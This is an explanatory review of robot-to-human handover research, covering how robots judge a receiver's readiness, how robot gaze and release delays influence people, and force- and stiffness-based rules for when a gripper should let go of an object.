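In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (2015), Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu studied receivers who want the object but aren't ready for it. They first recorded eight pairs of people unloading a dish rack. One person passed plates and cups, and the other put them on a shelf. In one of two rounds, the receiver also had to match a pattern on each item to a place on the shelf, which took longer.

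The givers responded by slowing down and, if necessary, waiting. They paused 79 times in 96 handovers with the extra task. In 35 of these pauses, they held the next item in front of their own body. They held it out to the receiver in only 3.

Huang and colleagues programmed a robot arm to behave the same way. A depth camera tracks the receiver's joints, and the software calculates how fast the receiver's hand is moving, how far the arm is extended and how close the hand is to the midpoint between the two partners. It then finds the 35 most similar moments in the recordings of human pairs and uses a majority vote among them to estimate what the receiver is doing, such as taking an item, putting it on the shelf or standing idle. In tests on recordings with the extra task, the software was right 85.4% of the time, or 91.7% if it discarded its least confident estimates. Always guessing the most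 common state would have been right 46.9% of the time. When a person takes longer than 1.36 seconds to put an item away, the average for someone without a second task, the robot slows down or waits.

In an experiment with 24 participants, the researchers compared this adaptive robot with two simpler ones. A proactive robot fetched the next item and held it out straight away, whether or not the person was ready. A reactive robot waited until the person was idle before fetching anything. In half the rounds, participants had to solve an arithmetic problem attached to each dish to find out where it belonged.

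Without the arithmetic, the three methods did not differ significantly. With it, the proactive robot gave the best team performance, but participants rated it the least fluent, intelligent, aware and patient. One participant recalled still trying to solve the problem while holding a plate, and "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate". The adaptive robot performed better than the reactive one and received similar ratings.

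Everyone in this experiment expected to take every dish, so the robot only had to judge when they were ready. The participant's comment is still relevant to consent, because it shows that an outstretched arm pressures people and can lead them to agree reluctantly. The human givers mostly avoided this by keeping the next dish close to their bodies, and a robot that is unsure about a person could do the same.

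In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to judge readiness during a longer task, in which a person builds a birdhouse and the robot brings gloves, wooden parts, brushes and paint in a basket. To collect the training data, a hidden operator controlled the robot in 20 sessions of about an hour each, with 565 handovers in both directions. The software learned to use the positions of 25 points on the participant's upper body to predict when the operator would drive the robot up, extend its arm and withdraw it.

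The model was right about 98% of the time on each of these three decisions for participants whose data it had not trained on. It chose the correct position for offering the basket (left, middle or right) only 74% of the time, partly because the operator had also looked at the objects on the desk. The researchers had balanced the timing data between moments with and without an action, so the timing scores don't show how often the robot would approach at the wrong time in ordinary use.

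The training treats whatever the operator did as correct, so if the operator brought a part too early, the software learned to do the same. Tian and colleagues also tried adding facial emotion, but it improved the predictions only a little, because the software recognised emotions poorly and the operator had mainly used them to judge how well a handover had gone. Twenty new participants then built birdhouses with the autonomous robot. It completed handovers successfully, though comparison with the human operator showed room for improvement. The basket makes the task easier because the person takes the item out of it, so the robot doesn't have to decide when to let go.

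A person can also be too busy to notice the robot. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), 24 people played a typing game on their phones while a robot brought cups on a tray. When the robot arrived silently, waited ten seconds and left, 19 of the 24 did not notice it. A short electronic sound on arrival got their attention.

In the second part, the robot brought two cups and indicated which one the participant should take. When it bowed and then turned to bring that cup closer, 46% of participants took it, about what guessing would achieve. When it added speech and a picture on its screen, 96% did. Participants had to remember a spoken instruction until they were ready to act, but they could look at the screen at any time.

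Nukala and colleagues did not let participants turn the service down, so their experiment has no data on refusal. But it does show that a robot shouldn't assume that someone who ignores it has refused. Before interpreting a lack of response, the robot has to make sure that the person has noticed the offer, for example by making a sound or asking a question.

### When the robot's gaze changes what people do

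People also watch the robot. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* cites several experiments in which human-like gaze by the robot improved the timing of handovers. For example, people reach sooner if the robot looks at the place where it will offer the object. This helps people coordinate, but it also means the robot partly causes the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

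Admoni, Dragan and colleagues tested how far a robot's gaze can influence what a person does with an object in *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014). A robot called HERB handed 32 participants coloured blocks, one at a time, to sort into a yellow box and a blue box. When its force sensor detected that the participant had grasped a block, HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes as a suggestion. For half of the participants, it always let go as its head began to turn. For the other half, it held on to the test blocks for about a second longer, until its head had finished turning.

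The most demanding test was the last block, which was 70% one colour and 30% the other. HERB always looked at the box for the minority colour, so following the suggestion meant sorting the block in a way few people would choose by themselves. The delay raised the share of participants who followed the suggestion from 19% to 63%. It also doubled the average time participants spent looking at HERB's head, from about 25 to 51 seconds. People had been concentrating on the robot's hand, and when the block did not come loose, many looked up to see why.

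The delay may do more than draw attention to the head movement. Among participants who recognised the movement as a suggestion, 83% of the 12 who experienced the delay followed the suggestion, compared with 33% of the 6 who did not experience it. Admoni and colleagues propose that people took the suggestion more seriously because they thought the pause was deliberate, but they did not test this. The groups are also small, and people who noticed the suggestion without the delay may have differed from the others in ways that affected their choice.

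The researchers also varied whether HERB looked at the participant's face before making its suggestion or made a similar head movement without looking at the face. This had no significant effect. HERB's head is a flat platform with cameras on it, so a robot with more recognisable eyes might get a different result.

The experimenters had told participants that HERB might make suggestions but that the sorting was up to them. Participants could put the block in either box without penalty, so in one sense they remained free. Half of the delay group said afterwards that they had followed HERB's suggestion on the last block, which makes the influence look more like open advice than a trick. But HERB got their attention by holding on to a block they were already trying to take, and they could not carry on with the task until HERB let go.

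The experiment tested where people put a block that the instructions had already told them to take, so it doesn't show that a robot can get people to accept things they don't want. But it gives designers a reason to be careful, especially with people who depend on the robot. Suppose a robot holds out a cup of pills and looks back and forth between the cup and a patient until the patient looks at the cup too. The robot has produced this joint attention, so it is poor evidence that the patient wants the pills. If the robot needs to know, it should ask, and make it as easy for the patient to say no as to say yes. It also shouldn't delay letting go of the cup to persuade a reluctant patient to take it.

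### People who are looking elsewhere

A robot can't tell from gaze alone whether a person wants an object, and with some people it can't even tell whether they are paying attention. A mechanic under a car, for example, can't look at the assistant who brings a wrench. Some receivers in the five-pair study held out a hand without looking up, and the givers had no trouble understanding them. A robot that required a glance would have missed some of the clearest requests in that study.

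The problem is more serious for blind people. A blind person may turn an ear towards the robot instead of their face, or hold out a hand without turning at all. A robot that waits for them to look at it before extending its arm may never offer them anything. If it also waits for them to look before letting go, it may keep hold of a glass that they have grasped firmly and are trying to take. Using cameras to estimate head orientation would not solve this, because the direction of a blind person's head doesn't show what they are attending to.

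A blind person also can't see the robot arrive, extend its arm or look at them. So the robot should say what it has brought and where it is holding the object, and ask whether they want it. A spoken "yes" and an open hand are much better evidence than anything the robot could learn from their eyes. One participant in the experiment by Nukala and colleagues had trouble telling left from right, so the robot may have to rephrase its directions. The same approach works for a sighted person absorbed in a book, though it briefly interrupts them.

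## What do forces on the object tell the robot?

When a person grasps a glass, their hand hides much of it from the robot's camera. The robot can still measure how hard the person pulls, lifts or pushes, but not how hard they squeeze, because pressure from opposite sides of the glass cancels out before it reaches the robot's wrist. A robot that relies on force therefore has to infer the person's grasp from how much of the object's weight they take. Human givers face a similar problem, and several release rules are based on how they solve it.

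### How people let go

In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers* (Chan, Parker and colleagues, 2012), pairs of people passed each other a baton with sensors that measured how hard each person squeezed it and how much of its weight each carried. Grip force was roughly linear in load force, so the giver's grip loosened steadily as the receiver took more of the weight. The giver kept the object safe by holding it tightly enough for the load that remained, while the receiver controlled the timing by how quickly they took the weight.

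In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (2018), Controzzi, Singh and colleagues measured when givers start to loosen their grip. Fourteen participants held out a 160-gram plastic block while an experimenter reached for it at one of three speeds, chosen at random. Each participant did 30 trials with their eyes open and 30 blindfolded.

With their eyes open, givers began to let go about 5 milliseconds after the experimenter touched the block, at all three reaching speeds. That is too quick to be a reaction to the touch, so they must have watched the hand approach and predicted when it would arrive. They also let go faster when the hand reached faster. When blindfolded, the same people took 108 milliseconds on average, which is typical of an automatic response to touch.

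Blindfolded givers loosened their grip faster after a harder collision, and they started sooner when the receiver's hand arrived at high speed. Controzzi and colleagues suggest that the touch has to exceed some threshold before these givers respond, and that a fast hand reaches that threshold sooner. A robot that waits for a force threshold works in much the same way, although its sensors can respond faster than human nerves.

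The givers in this experiment knew that the experimenter was reaching for the block to take it, so their early start shows how people let go when they are sure of the receiver's aim. They might well wait longer if the hand could be reaching for something else.

Khanna, Björkman and Smith recorded 8,672 handovers for *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023). Thirteen pairs of people passed a baton back and forth across a table while chatting. The baton normally weighed 0.8 kg. In one variation, lead weights brought it to 1.8 kg, and in another the giver closed their eyes until the baton had left their hand. The times below are averages of the 13 pairs' means.

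| Setting | Handovers | Time from the receiver's first touch to the giver's release | Pairs that took significantly longer than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,999 | 483 ms | |
| Heavier baton | 2,764 | 560 ms | 9 of 13 |
| Giver's eyes closed | 2,909 | 579 ms | 10 of 13 |

Receivers pulled harder on the heavier baton, but the pull grew by less than the weight did. They also pulled harder, relative to the weight, when the giver's eyes were closed. Khanna and colleagues think a giver who can't see holds on longer, which forces the receiver to pull harder. People who take objects from a robot without a camera may also have to pull harder.

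The recordings also show that, on average in every pair, the receiver was squeezing harder than the giver before taking most of the weight. This is useful because a robot can measure the weight but not the receiver's squeeze. If a person is carrying more than half of an object's weight, they have probably already gripped it. However, everyone in the experiment held the baton between their fingers and thumb, as instructed. Someone who supports a tray on an open palm can carry all of its weight without gripping it.

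### Letting go above a fixed pull

The simplest rule, and the most common, is to let go when the person pulls harder than a set amount. A typical version works as follows:

1. The robot stops at the point of exchange and records the force at its wrist while nobody is touching the object.
2. It subtracts this value from every later reading, which leaves only the force that the person applies.
3. It calculates how much of that force points in the expected direction, usually upwards or towards the person.
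4. It opens the gripper when the result exceeds the threshold.

Hendrich, Liebrecht and colleagues, in *Optimal Interaction Forces for Natural Robot-Human Handover*, tried nine release thresholds between 0.5 and 20 N with objects of different weights. Users gave the best scores to thresholds of 1 N or less, and everyone disliked thresholds above 10 N. They accepted a higher threshold for a heavier object. Whether the arm was stiff or used compliant control, which lets it yield a little when someone pushes it, made little difference.

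The second study by Controzzi and colleagues points the same way. Eleven men took the 160-gram block from a robotic hand on a stationary arm. The hand began to open when the force at its wrist exceeded either 0.34 N or 0.8 N, which happened about 29 or 74 milliseconds after contact. It then reduced its grip from 6.5 N to zero along a curve similar to that of human givers:

grip = 6.5 N × (1 − 3s² + 2s³),

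where s is the fraction of the release time that has passed. The grip falls slowly at first, reaches half its starting value at the midpoint and levels off towards the end. The researchers varied the release time between 155 and 800 milliseconds, and each participant completed 144 trials.

Participants were more satisfied when the hand started earlier and opened faster. The more sensitive trigger improved ratings when the whole handover took about 430 or 630 milliseconds, but made no difference in the fastest and slowest handovers, which took about 230 and 830 milliseconds. Participants described the fastest release as too early only three times in the whole experiment. Over ten repetitions, ratings of fast releases rose while ratings of slow ones fell.

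These results support a low threshold for a light object that the person is definitely taking. Neither experiment tested what happens with a low threshold when somebody touches the object by accident. Hendrich and colleagues acknowledge that with a low threshold, an accidental touch can trigger a release and increase the risk of a drop, while a high threshold makes people "wrestle the object away from the robot".

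The effect of a fixed threshold also depends heavily on the object's weight. If a robot lets go at an upward force of 1 N, a person lifting a 2 N cup already carries half its weight when the gripper opens. A person lifting a 10 N jug carries only a tenth and suddenly has to support the other 9 N.

### Letting go when the person carries a set share of the weight

A load-share rule avoids this problem by scaling the threshold to the object's weight. The robot first weighs the object with its wrist sensor. When the person starts to take the object, the downward force on the wrist falls by the amount they are carrying, and the robot lets go once this drop reaches a set fraction of the object's weight. The rule also needs a minimum force, because a small fraction of a light object's weight would be too small to distinguish from sensor noise.

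Suppose a robot lets go when

upward force ≥ the larger of 0.8 × weight and 0.5 N.

For a 10 N object, such as a full one-litre bottle, the person has to lift with 8 N, or 80% of the weight, before the robot opens its gripper. The robot is still carrying 2 N at that point, so the person's load rises by only a quarter. For a 4 N glass of water, the threshold is 3.2 N. For a 0.2 N toothbrush, 80% of the weight is only 0.16 N, so the minimum of 0.5 N applies instead, as it does for anything lighter than 0.625 N, or about 64 grams.

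The rule therefore works better for the bottle than for the toothbrush. A person is unlikely to lift the bottle with 8 N by accident, and anyone who can lift it that hard can probably hold it. But a sleeve or a knuckle could easily nudge the toothbrush with the 0.5 N that triggers a release. That force is also two and a half times the toothbrush's weight, so a person who only supports the toothbrush never triggers a release and has to push or pull it upwards against the robot's grip.

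A high fraction makes early release less likely but late release more likely. A person who lifts the bottle with 6 N, expecting the robot to let go, may stop trying because they think it is refusing. A lower fraction would help them but leave them with more weight to catch. Some robots use the fraction only as a first condition. Khanna and colleagues describe a controller that prepares to let go when the person carries half of the weight, but opens the gripper only after a pull.

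The direction of the pull also matters. If a person pulls the bottle straight towards themselves, the downward force at the robot's wrist hardly changes, however hard they pull, so a robot that follows only the load-share rule will hold on until they lift.

### Loosening in proportion to the load

Under both previous rules, the robot makes a single decision to open its gripper. With a proportional rule, the robot instead adjusts its grip continuously, as the human givers did in Chan's study. It squeezes less as the person takes more of the object's weight, and more if they give some back.

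With the 4 N glass from the earlier example, each of the robot's two fingers has to press with at least 1 N for every newton the robot carries. A designer might add a safety margin of half and a small reserve:

grip = 1.5 × load on the robot + 0.5 N.

The robot squeezes the glass with 6.5 N before anyone touches it. When the person supports 1 N of its weight, the load on the robot falls to 3 N and its grip to 5 N. When they support the full weight, the grip falls to the 0.5 N reserve, and a light tug pulls the glass free.

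The accidental 1 N nudge from below, described earlier, also lowers the grip to 5 N, but the robot still holds the glass securely. When the person's hand moves away, the load and the grip return to their previous values. The proportional rule needs a gripper that can control its force precisely and quickly, and many simple grippers can only open and close.

Chan and colleagues built a controller of this kind for the PR2, a two-armed research robot. Mohandes and colleagues point out that it handed objects over only vertically. This matters because a sideways pull adds to the load. If a person pulls the 4 N glass towards themselves with 3 N, the total load on the robot's fingers is √(4² + 3²) = 5 N. A robot that applied the formula to the total load would grip with 8 N, and its grip would tighten as the person pulled harder. If it counted only the vertical load, its grip would stay at 6.5 N,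 and the person would have to pull with a little over 5 N to get the glass out.

The table compares three rules for the same glass. The fixed-pull robot lets go when the pull upwards or towards the person reaches 2 N. The load-share robot lets go when the person carries 80% of the weight. The proportional robot uses the formula above with the vertical load only.

| What the person does | Fixed pull | Load share | Proportional grip |
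|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the whole glass | Lets go | Lets go | Loosens to 0.5 N |
| Pulls it towards themselves with 3 N without lifting | Lets go | Holds | Stays at 6.5 N |
| Closes a hand round it, carries 1 N and waits | Holds | Holds | Loosens to 5 N |
| Knocks it from below with 2.5 N | Lets go | Holds | Loosens to 2.75 N, then tightens again |
| Presses it down with 2 N | Holds | Holds | Tightens to 9.5 N |

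None of the three is best in every row. A robot could combine them, for example by loosening in proportion to the load and opening fully only after a sustained pull.

When to finish letting go is a separate question from when to start. According to Controzzi and colleagues, Chan's group found that people did not find a handover safe or coordinated if it ended as soon as they were supporting the object's full weight. A robot can accommodate both this finding and the preference for fast releases by starting early, loosening quickly and keeping a slight grip until the person moves the object away.

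### Starting before the person pulls

In proactive release, the robot starts to let go at early signs of a grasp, before the person has to pull hard. When the person grasps the object, they usually jolt it slightly and change the pressure on the robot's fingertips. The robot can respond by loosening its grip, then opening completely if a light pull follows. If none does, it should tighten its grip again.

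*Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2025) cites an experiment in which proactive rules based on these two signals gave the best results. Proactive release also resembles what sighted givers do, although they use their eyes to begin releasing at the moment of contact. A robot could copy this more closely by tracking the approaching hand with a camera.

A proactive robot starts to release the object on weaker evidence, which is risky because a person may disturb the grip without wanting to take the object, for example by steadying a wobbling glass or bumping it while reaching for a book. Loosening slightly does little harm if the robot can tighten again in time, so its gripper needs to open and close quickly. The robot should also wait longer before letting go of a full glass than of a napkin. It can move the object a little to test the person's hold, a method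 that Li and colleagues compared with threshold rules.

### Adjusting the release to the object's weight

People take longer to hand over heavier things, so a robot trained to release one object may release a lighter or heavier one at the wrong time. Khanna and colleagues found this problem in an earlier controller, a neural network trained on forces from the 0.8 kg baton. In a test, 95% of 20 participants ranked the controller as more natural than a pull rule and a load-share rule. But with objects much lighter or heavier than the baton, it was neither the fastest nor the most natural.

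For the 2025 version, they recorded another 3,235 handovers by five pairs, using five new baton weights, which brought the total to seven weights between 0.8 and 2 kg. The new network receives the object's weight and the last 0.83 seconds of vertical and horizontal force. It learned to recognise the pattern that occurs when human givers begin to loosen their grip, and the robot opens its gripper when the network detects that pattern in the robot's wrist readings.

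The researchers tested it with three boxes that looked identical but weighed 90 grams, 0.9 kg and 1.18 kg. They compared it with a rule that released the box when the pull reached 4 N and another that released it when the robot carried less than half the box's weight. Whichever rule was in control, the computer also recorded when the other two would have opened the gripper.

| | 0.9 kg box | 1.18 kg box |
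|---|---|---|
| Weight-adaptive release would have been first | 62% | 71% |
| Pull rule would have been first | 37% | 29% |
| Load-share rule would have been first | One handover | None |
| Handovers in which the adaptive rule never triggered | 1 | 2 |
| Handovers in which the pull rule never triggered | 92 | 85 |
| Handovers in which the load-share rule never triggered | 10 | 16 |

The percentages come from about 360 handovers of each box. Participants rated the adaptive release as more natural than either alternative for both boxes. They also found the 0.9 kg box easier to take with the adaptive release than with either alternative. They found the 1.18 kg box easier to take with the adaptive release than with the load-share rule, but not significantly easier than with the pull rule.

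Khanna and colleagues conclude from the missing triggers that a pull threshold may not reliably detect that a person is trying to take an object. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trigger could be missing only if a different rule had already opened the gripper. The person then had no reason to keep pulling, and might have reached 4 N a moment later if the robot had held on. So although people often took the boxes without needing a 4 N pull, we can't tell from the counts how often a robot with a 4 N threshold would have failed to let go.

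With the 90-gram box, the load-share robot sometimes let go before the participant had reached the box, because half of the box's weight is about 0.44 N, which was below the noise of the robot's sensor. The adaptive method had no advantage here, because the researchers had no training data for objects lighter than 0.8 kg and used the 4 N pull rule for them instead. Objects this light include a glass of water, a cup of pills and a toothbrush.

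No box fell during the experiment, but the robot's wide gripper would have kept a box from falling even after it opened. The gripper's width probably also explains why participants did not rate any rule as significantly safer than the others. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about drops, although its evidence about ease and naturalness is good.

A robot can also signal an object's weight before people touch it. In a related test, Khanna and colleagues had the robot speed up more gently when it carried a heavier box, as people tend to do. Twenty participants found it easier to anticipate and prepare for the weight, though they did not feel significantly safer. Someone who expects a heavy box can lift firmly from the start, which makes the force easier for the robot to interpret.

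### Separating the person's pull from the robot's own movement

People often reach for an object while the giver's arm is still moving. Participants in a study by Hendrich and colleagues complained about having to wait for the robot to stop. But the arm's motion also produces forces at the wrist. If the gripper and object together have a mass of 1 kg, accelerating them at 2 metres per second squared takes 2 N, which is more force than many people prefer to pull with. Hendrich's group therefore also used sensors in the gripper, which the arm's motion disturbs less.

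Penzotti and Controzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover*, used the robot's proprioception, its measurements of its own joint positions and speeds. Before the handover, the robot moves the object through a planned series of motions and estimates ten quantities: the mass of the gripper and object, the three coordinates of their centre of mass, and six numbers that describe how the mass is distributed. It can then predict the force that its own movement should produce at any moment, and subtract it:

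force from the person = measured force − force predicted from the robot's movement.

The prediction always has some error. While the person's hand is more than 50 cm away, the robot records the largest error in each direction of push and twist. Once the hand comes closer, the robot lets go as soon as the error in any direction exceeds its recorded maximum by 50%. The robot thus sets its thresholds during each approach, and they are higher when its movement causes more noise.

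Fifteen participants took a light plastic block from the moving robot in 180 trials without a failure. The robot detected the handover about 30 milliseconds after the person had a secure grasp, a delay comparable to those of human givers. Communication delays then added another 86 milliseconds before the robotic hand started to open. With hardware like this, interpreting the forces better can remove only part of the wait.

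Penzotti and Controzzi also had the robot open faster when the person reached faster, as human givers do. They compared this adaptive release with a fixed slow release and a fixed fast one. Participants rated the robot's timing from −3 (too late) to +3 (too early), with 0 meaning good coordination. The slow release felt late at both reaching speeds. When people reached slowly, their ratings of the adaptive and fast releases did not differ significantly. When they reached quickly, the adaptive release felt late more often than the fast one.

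Copying the human pattern was therefore no better than opening the gripper quickly. But the block weighed less than 100 grams, so the result may not apply to a full jug. The people recorded by Khanna and colleagues took longer to hand over a heavy baton, probably out of caution. A fast release also leaves the robot less time to notice a weak grasp.

The method detects the start of contact well, but it doesn't identify the kind of contact. Any push or twist above the threshold makes the robot open its hand if the person's hand is within 50 cm. This was safe in the experiment because Penzotti and Controzzi had asked participants to grasp the block as soon as they could reach it. At a crowded dinner table, many hands come that close without reaching for the glass the robot is holding, so an accidental bump could make it let go.

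### Combining joint torques with a camera

Mohandes and colleagues tried to identify the kind of contact directly. Their robot arm has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. Ten volunteers performed each of six actions 30 times on a bottle in the arm's grip: pulling, pulling up, pushing, bumping, holding and doing nothing. A neural network learned to recognise the actions from one second of torque readings, taken 40 times per second. The robot should let go when it detects a pull, an upward pull or a hold, and keep its grip otherwise.

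The combined version also uses the wrist camera described earlier. It lets go only if the torques indicate a taking action and the camera detects at least three fingertips round the bottle. Thirty new trials of each action gave the following numbers of correct responses:

| Action | Right response | Torque only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Hold | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bump | Hold | 25 | 28 | 30 |
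| Push | Hold | 27 | 0 | 29 |
| Hold | Let go | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Pull | Let go | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Upward pull | Let go | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Total out of 180 | | 162 (90%) | 142 (79%) | 177 (98%) |

The two sensors complement each other well on bumps and pushes. A hand that bumps the bottle rarely has three fingertips around it, and a push produces different torques from a pull. Using both sensors gave 15 more correct responses than using torque alone, and 7 of those were responses to bumps and pushes.

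The other 8 are harder to explain because they come from holds and pulls, where the robot should let go. Requiring a second signal can only make the robot let go less often, so it can't correct a failure to let go. The participants may have performed these actions more clearly in the combined trials, or the difference may be due to chance. The experiment suggests that the camera helps prevent early release, but doesn't show that it also prevents late release.

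In a later thesis, *A Novel Release Controller for Robot to Human Object Handover* (Mohandes, 2023), 30 people took the bottle normally and rated the robot out of five. The torque network scored 4.2 for smoothness, compared with 3.3 for a simpler rule based on the estimated force at the gripper. It also scored higher for ease of taking and similarity to a human handover. Adding the camera to the torque network made no significant difference to any rating. This would make sense if the camera mainly prevents mistakes during bumps and pushes, since these participants were only taking the bottle.

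The thesis also describes the system's limits. Mohandes tested it with one bottle and one arm position, and a different position would change the torques at every joint. The network needs one second of data to recognise an action, about twice as long as people take for the entire physical transfer. A person who expects the robot to respond as quickly as a human giver may be tugging by then.

Counting a hold as a reason to let go is debatable. The man on the phone who steadies his tea holds the cup with several fingers but doesn't pull. This robot would let go before he was ready. The experiment would count that release as a success because the researchers had decided in advance which actions meant that a person wanted the object, and asked the participants to perform them.

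### What if the person takes the object in a different way?

All these rules rely on people pulling or lifting an object in the expected way when they want it. Healthy adults usually do this when they take a light object at chest height and know what the robot is waiting for. Other people may want the object just as much but not produce the right force.

A polite or cautious person may close their hand round the object and wait for the robot to let go. A robot that waits to feel a pull, or to feel the person take some of the weight, would keep holding on, and the handover would stall. Someone who holds out a hand, like some of the receivers Strabala and colleagues observed, may support the object from below without pulling.

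Someone with arthritis may be able to hold a light cup in both hands but not tug it with 4 N. For them, a rule meant to prevent drops can make the robot impossible to use. A person in a low chair may naturally pull a cup down from a gripper above them. Mohandes lists pulling down, along with bumping and pushing, as an action the robot should resist. The proportional rule is even less suitable, because a downward pull makes the robot squeeze harder.

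Engineers can make a robot respond to a wider range of actions, such as a steady pull in any direction or more of the patterns it can learn from fingertip sensors. Each added action could also make the robot let go by mistake, so the extra sensitivity is most useful when the robot can check the grasp by other means.

The assumption can also fail when someone pulls on an object without wanting it, as with the visitor who grabs a falling cup. A more precise sensor would measure her lift more accurately, but it would not show whether she wanted the cup. Force is good evidence of whether someone is trying to take an object, but it is evidence of willingness only if the person had a real alternative to pulling.

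A robot can make that alternative clearer by explaining its rule. The robots that Hendrich and colleagues tested said aloud when they were ready to hand something over. A robot could add, "Pull gently if you'd like it, or leave it and I'll put it on the table." The person would then know that pulling counts as acceptance and that they can avoid accepting by doing nothing. This comes close to meeting Bolinger's two conditions for consent. It would also help someone who is politely waiting for the robot to let go first, though a person who can't pull would still need another way to say yes.

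## Can the robot test whether the person has a firm grasp?

A robot can move the object slightly and measure how the person's hand responds, instead of waiting for a pull. This suits people who are too polite or too weak to tug, since they only have to hold on while the robot moves.

Roboticists call this approach interactive perception. In their 2016 survey *Interactive Perception*, Bohg, Hausman and colleagues argue that acting on the world creates sensory signals that would not otherwise exist. A robot can also interpret these signals more easily, because it knows which action produced them.

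Stanford University has patented a version of this test for handovers. According to *Tactile Gesture Interpretation for Safe Human-Robot Handovers*, the robot moves the object to test the person's grip, calculates how stiff the grip is, and uses the result to decide whether to let go. Stanford lists the invention as a prototype. Li and colleagues have developed the idea further and tested it on people.

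### Why the robot moves the object both ways

If a robot lowers a glass by a few millimetres, it meets resistance from either knuckles underneath the glass or fingers closed round it. If the robot then raises the glass, the glass lifts clear of the knuckles, but closed fingers hold it back.

Experiments on the human arm support the assumption that a closed hand resists in both directions. In *Endpoint stiffness magnitude increases linearly with a stronger power grasp* (2020), Takagi, Xiong and colleagues asked ten people to grip a handle while a machine shifted it by 7 mm in eight horizontal directions. The hand resisted about equally in opposite directions. When people gripped with 20 N instead of 5 N, an overall measure of this resistance rose by only 37%. The amount of resistance is therefore a poor guide to how tightly someone is squeezing, but even a light grip produces some.

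Moving the object may also change the grip. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* (2024), Willemet, Roël and colleagues had 20 people hold a 293-gram object between finger and thumb while distracted by a nature documentary. Motors raised or lowered the load by 0.5 N. People tightened their grip when the load rose and loosened it when the load fell. A robot that lowers a glass into someone's hand also adds to the load, so it may cause some of the firmness it measures.

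### Two slopes that describe the contact

The method represents the contact between hand and object with two numbers. Let u be the vertical velocity at which the robot intends to move, and f the vertical force that the person's hand exerts on the object. Both are positive upwards. Apart from measurement noise,

f = a × u when the robot intends to move up (u > 0),

f = b × u when the robot intends to move down (u < 0).

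The slopes a and b are in newtons per metre per second. They are negative if the hand resists, because its force opposes the movement. The graph of f against u is two straight lines that meet at zero, so the function is piecewise linear. Two lines are needed to represent cases such as knuckles under a glass, where the resistance is different in each direction.

The model uses the gripper's intended velocity, u, because a hand can stop the gripper from moving. The robot's compliant control sets u in proportion to the distance between the gripper and its target position, up to a top speed. If the person holds the glass still, the gripper hardly moves, but u and the force on the hand both stay high.

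Li and colleagues estimate a and b by Bayesian linear regression. The calculation starts from a range of plausible slopes and narrows it as readings arrive, which gives a best estimate of each slope and a measure of its uncertainty. The robot updates the estimates 200 times a second from its latest 200 readings, so they always reflect the past second. If the starting ranges for a and b are independent, the uncertainty of each slope follows

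1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + (sum of u²)/β,

where σ is the standard deviation of the slope, σ₀ is its value before any readings, and β is the variance of the noise in the force. The sum covers only the readings in that slope's direction, so a robot that moves only downwards learns nothing about a. Faster movements are more informative, because doubling u has the same effect as taking four times as many readings.

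### Three forces the person must be able to exert

The robot lets go of an object of weight L if the model indicates that the person could exert each of three forces on it:

- 0.5 × L upwards, as evidence that they can support the object;
- 0.5 N upwards;
- 0.5 N downwards, written as −0.5 N.

The two 0.5 N forces check that the person can resist small disturbances from above and below, and are small enough to keep the handover smooth. For objects heavier than 1 N, the upward force is redundant because half the object's weight is already more than 0.5 N.

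The robot calculates the forces the model predicts for all intended velocities from its top downward speed to its top upward speed, then checks whether the three target forces fall within that range. The person doesn't have to produce those targets during the handover.

The table applies this test to a glass that weighs 4 N. The targets for this glass are 2 N, 0.5 N and −0.5 N. The slopes and the top speed of 0.1 metres per second are invented for illustration.

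| Contact | Slope up (a) | Slope down (b) | Forces within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers closed round the glass | −20 | −40 | −2 to 4 N | Lets go |
| Knuckles under the glass | 0 | −40 | 0 to 4 N | Holds, because −0.5 N is out of reach |
| Hand resting on the rim | −20 | 0 | −2 to 0 N | Holds, because 0.5 N and 2 N are out of reach |
| Weak grasp | −10 | −15 | −1 to 1.5 N | Holds, because 2 N is out of reach |

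In the first row, moving up at 0.1 metres per second gives −20 × 0.1 = −2 N, and moving down gives −40 × −0.1 = 4 N.

A robot that has only just touched the hand can't be sure of these slopes. Li and colleagues therefore require the targets to be within reach for every pair of slopes in a region that, according to the model, contains the true pair with 99% probability. With two slopes, this region extends about three standard deviations on either side of each estimate.

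Suppose the best estimates are −20 and −40, as in the first row, the robot has moved at 0.03 metres per second in each direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 N, and σ₀ is 30. After four readings in each direction, or 0.02 seconds, σ is about 8 for both slopes. The upward slope could be anything from −44 to +4, a range that includes no resistance at all, so the robot holds on. After 20 readings in each direction, σ has fallen to 3.7. Even the weakest plausible grasp could now exert 0.9 N downwards and 2.9 N upwards, so the robot lets go. Real readings taken so close together would not be fully independent, so the robot would probably need more.

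The test relies on extrapolation, because the hand in this example resists the downward movement with only 1.2 N at 0.03 metres per second, and the 4 N is a prediction for top speed. A weak or wet hand might resist the gentle movement but slip before it reached 4 N. The test also checks for only half of the object's weight. The woman with weak hands could pass it by supporting 5 N of a 10 N jug, and then drop the jug when the robot let go and she had to support all 10 N.

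### Choosing the most informative movement

Ten times a second, the robot chooses where to move next. It considers 11 heights within 2 cm of the gripper's current position and simulates the next quarter of a second for each. From the predicted velocities, it calculates how much each movement would reduce its uncertainty. It can calculate this before moving because σ depends on how the robot moves, not on how hard the hand resists.

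Li and colleagues measure the reduction as a fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For two independent slopes,

information gain = ln(σ before / σ after) for a + ln(σ before / σ after) for b.

Suppose σ is 12 for the upward slope and 4 for the downward slope. If moving up would reduce the first σ to 4, the gain is ln(12/4), or 1.10. If moving down would reduce the second σ to 3, the gain is only ln(4/3), or 0.29, so the robot moves up. Its score for each option also includes a penalty for distance, which discourages large movements that would gain little.

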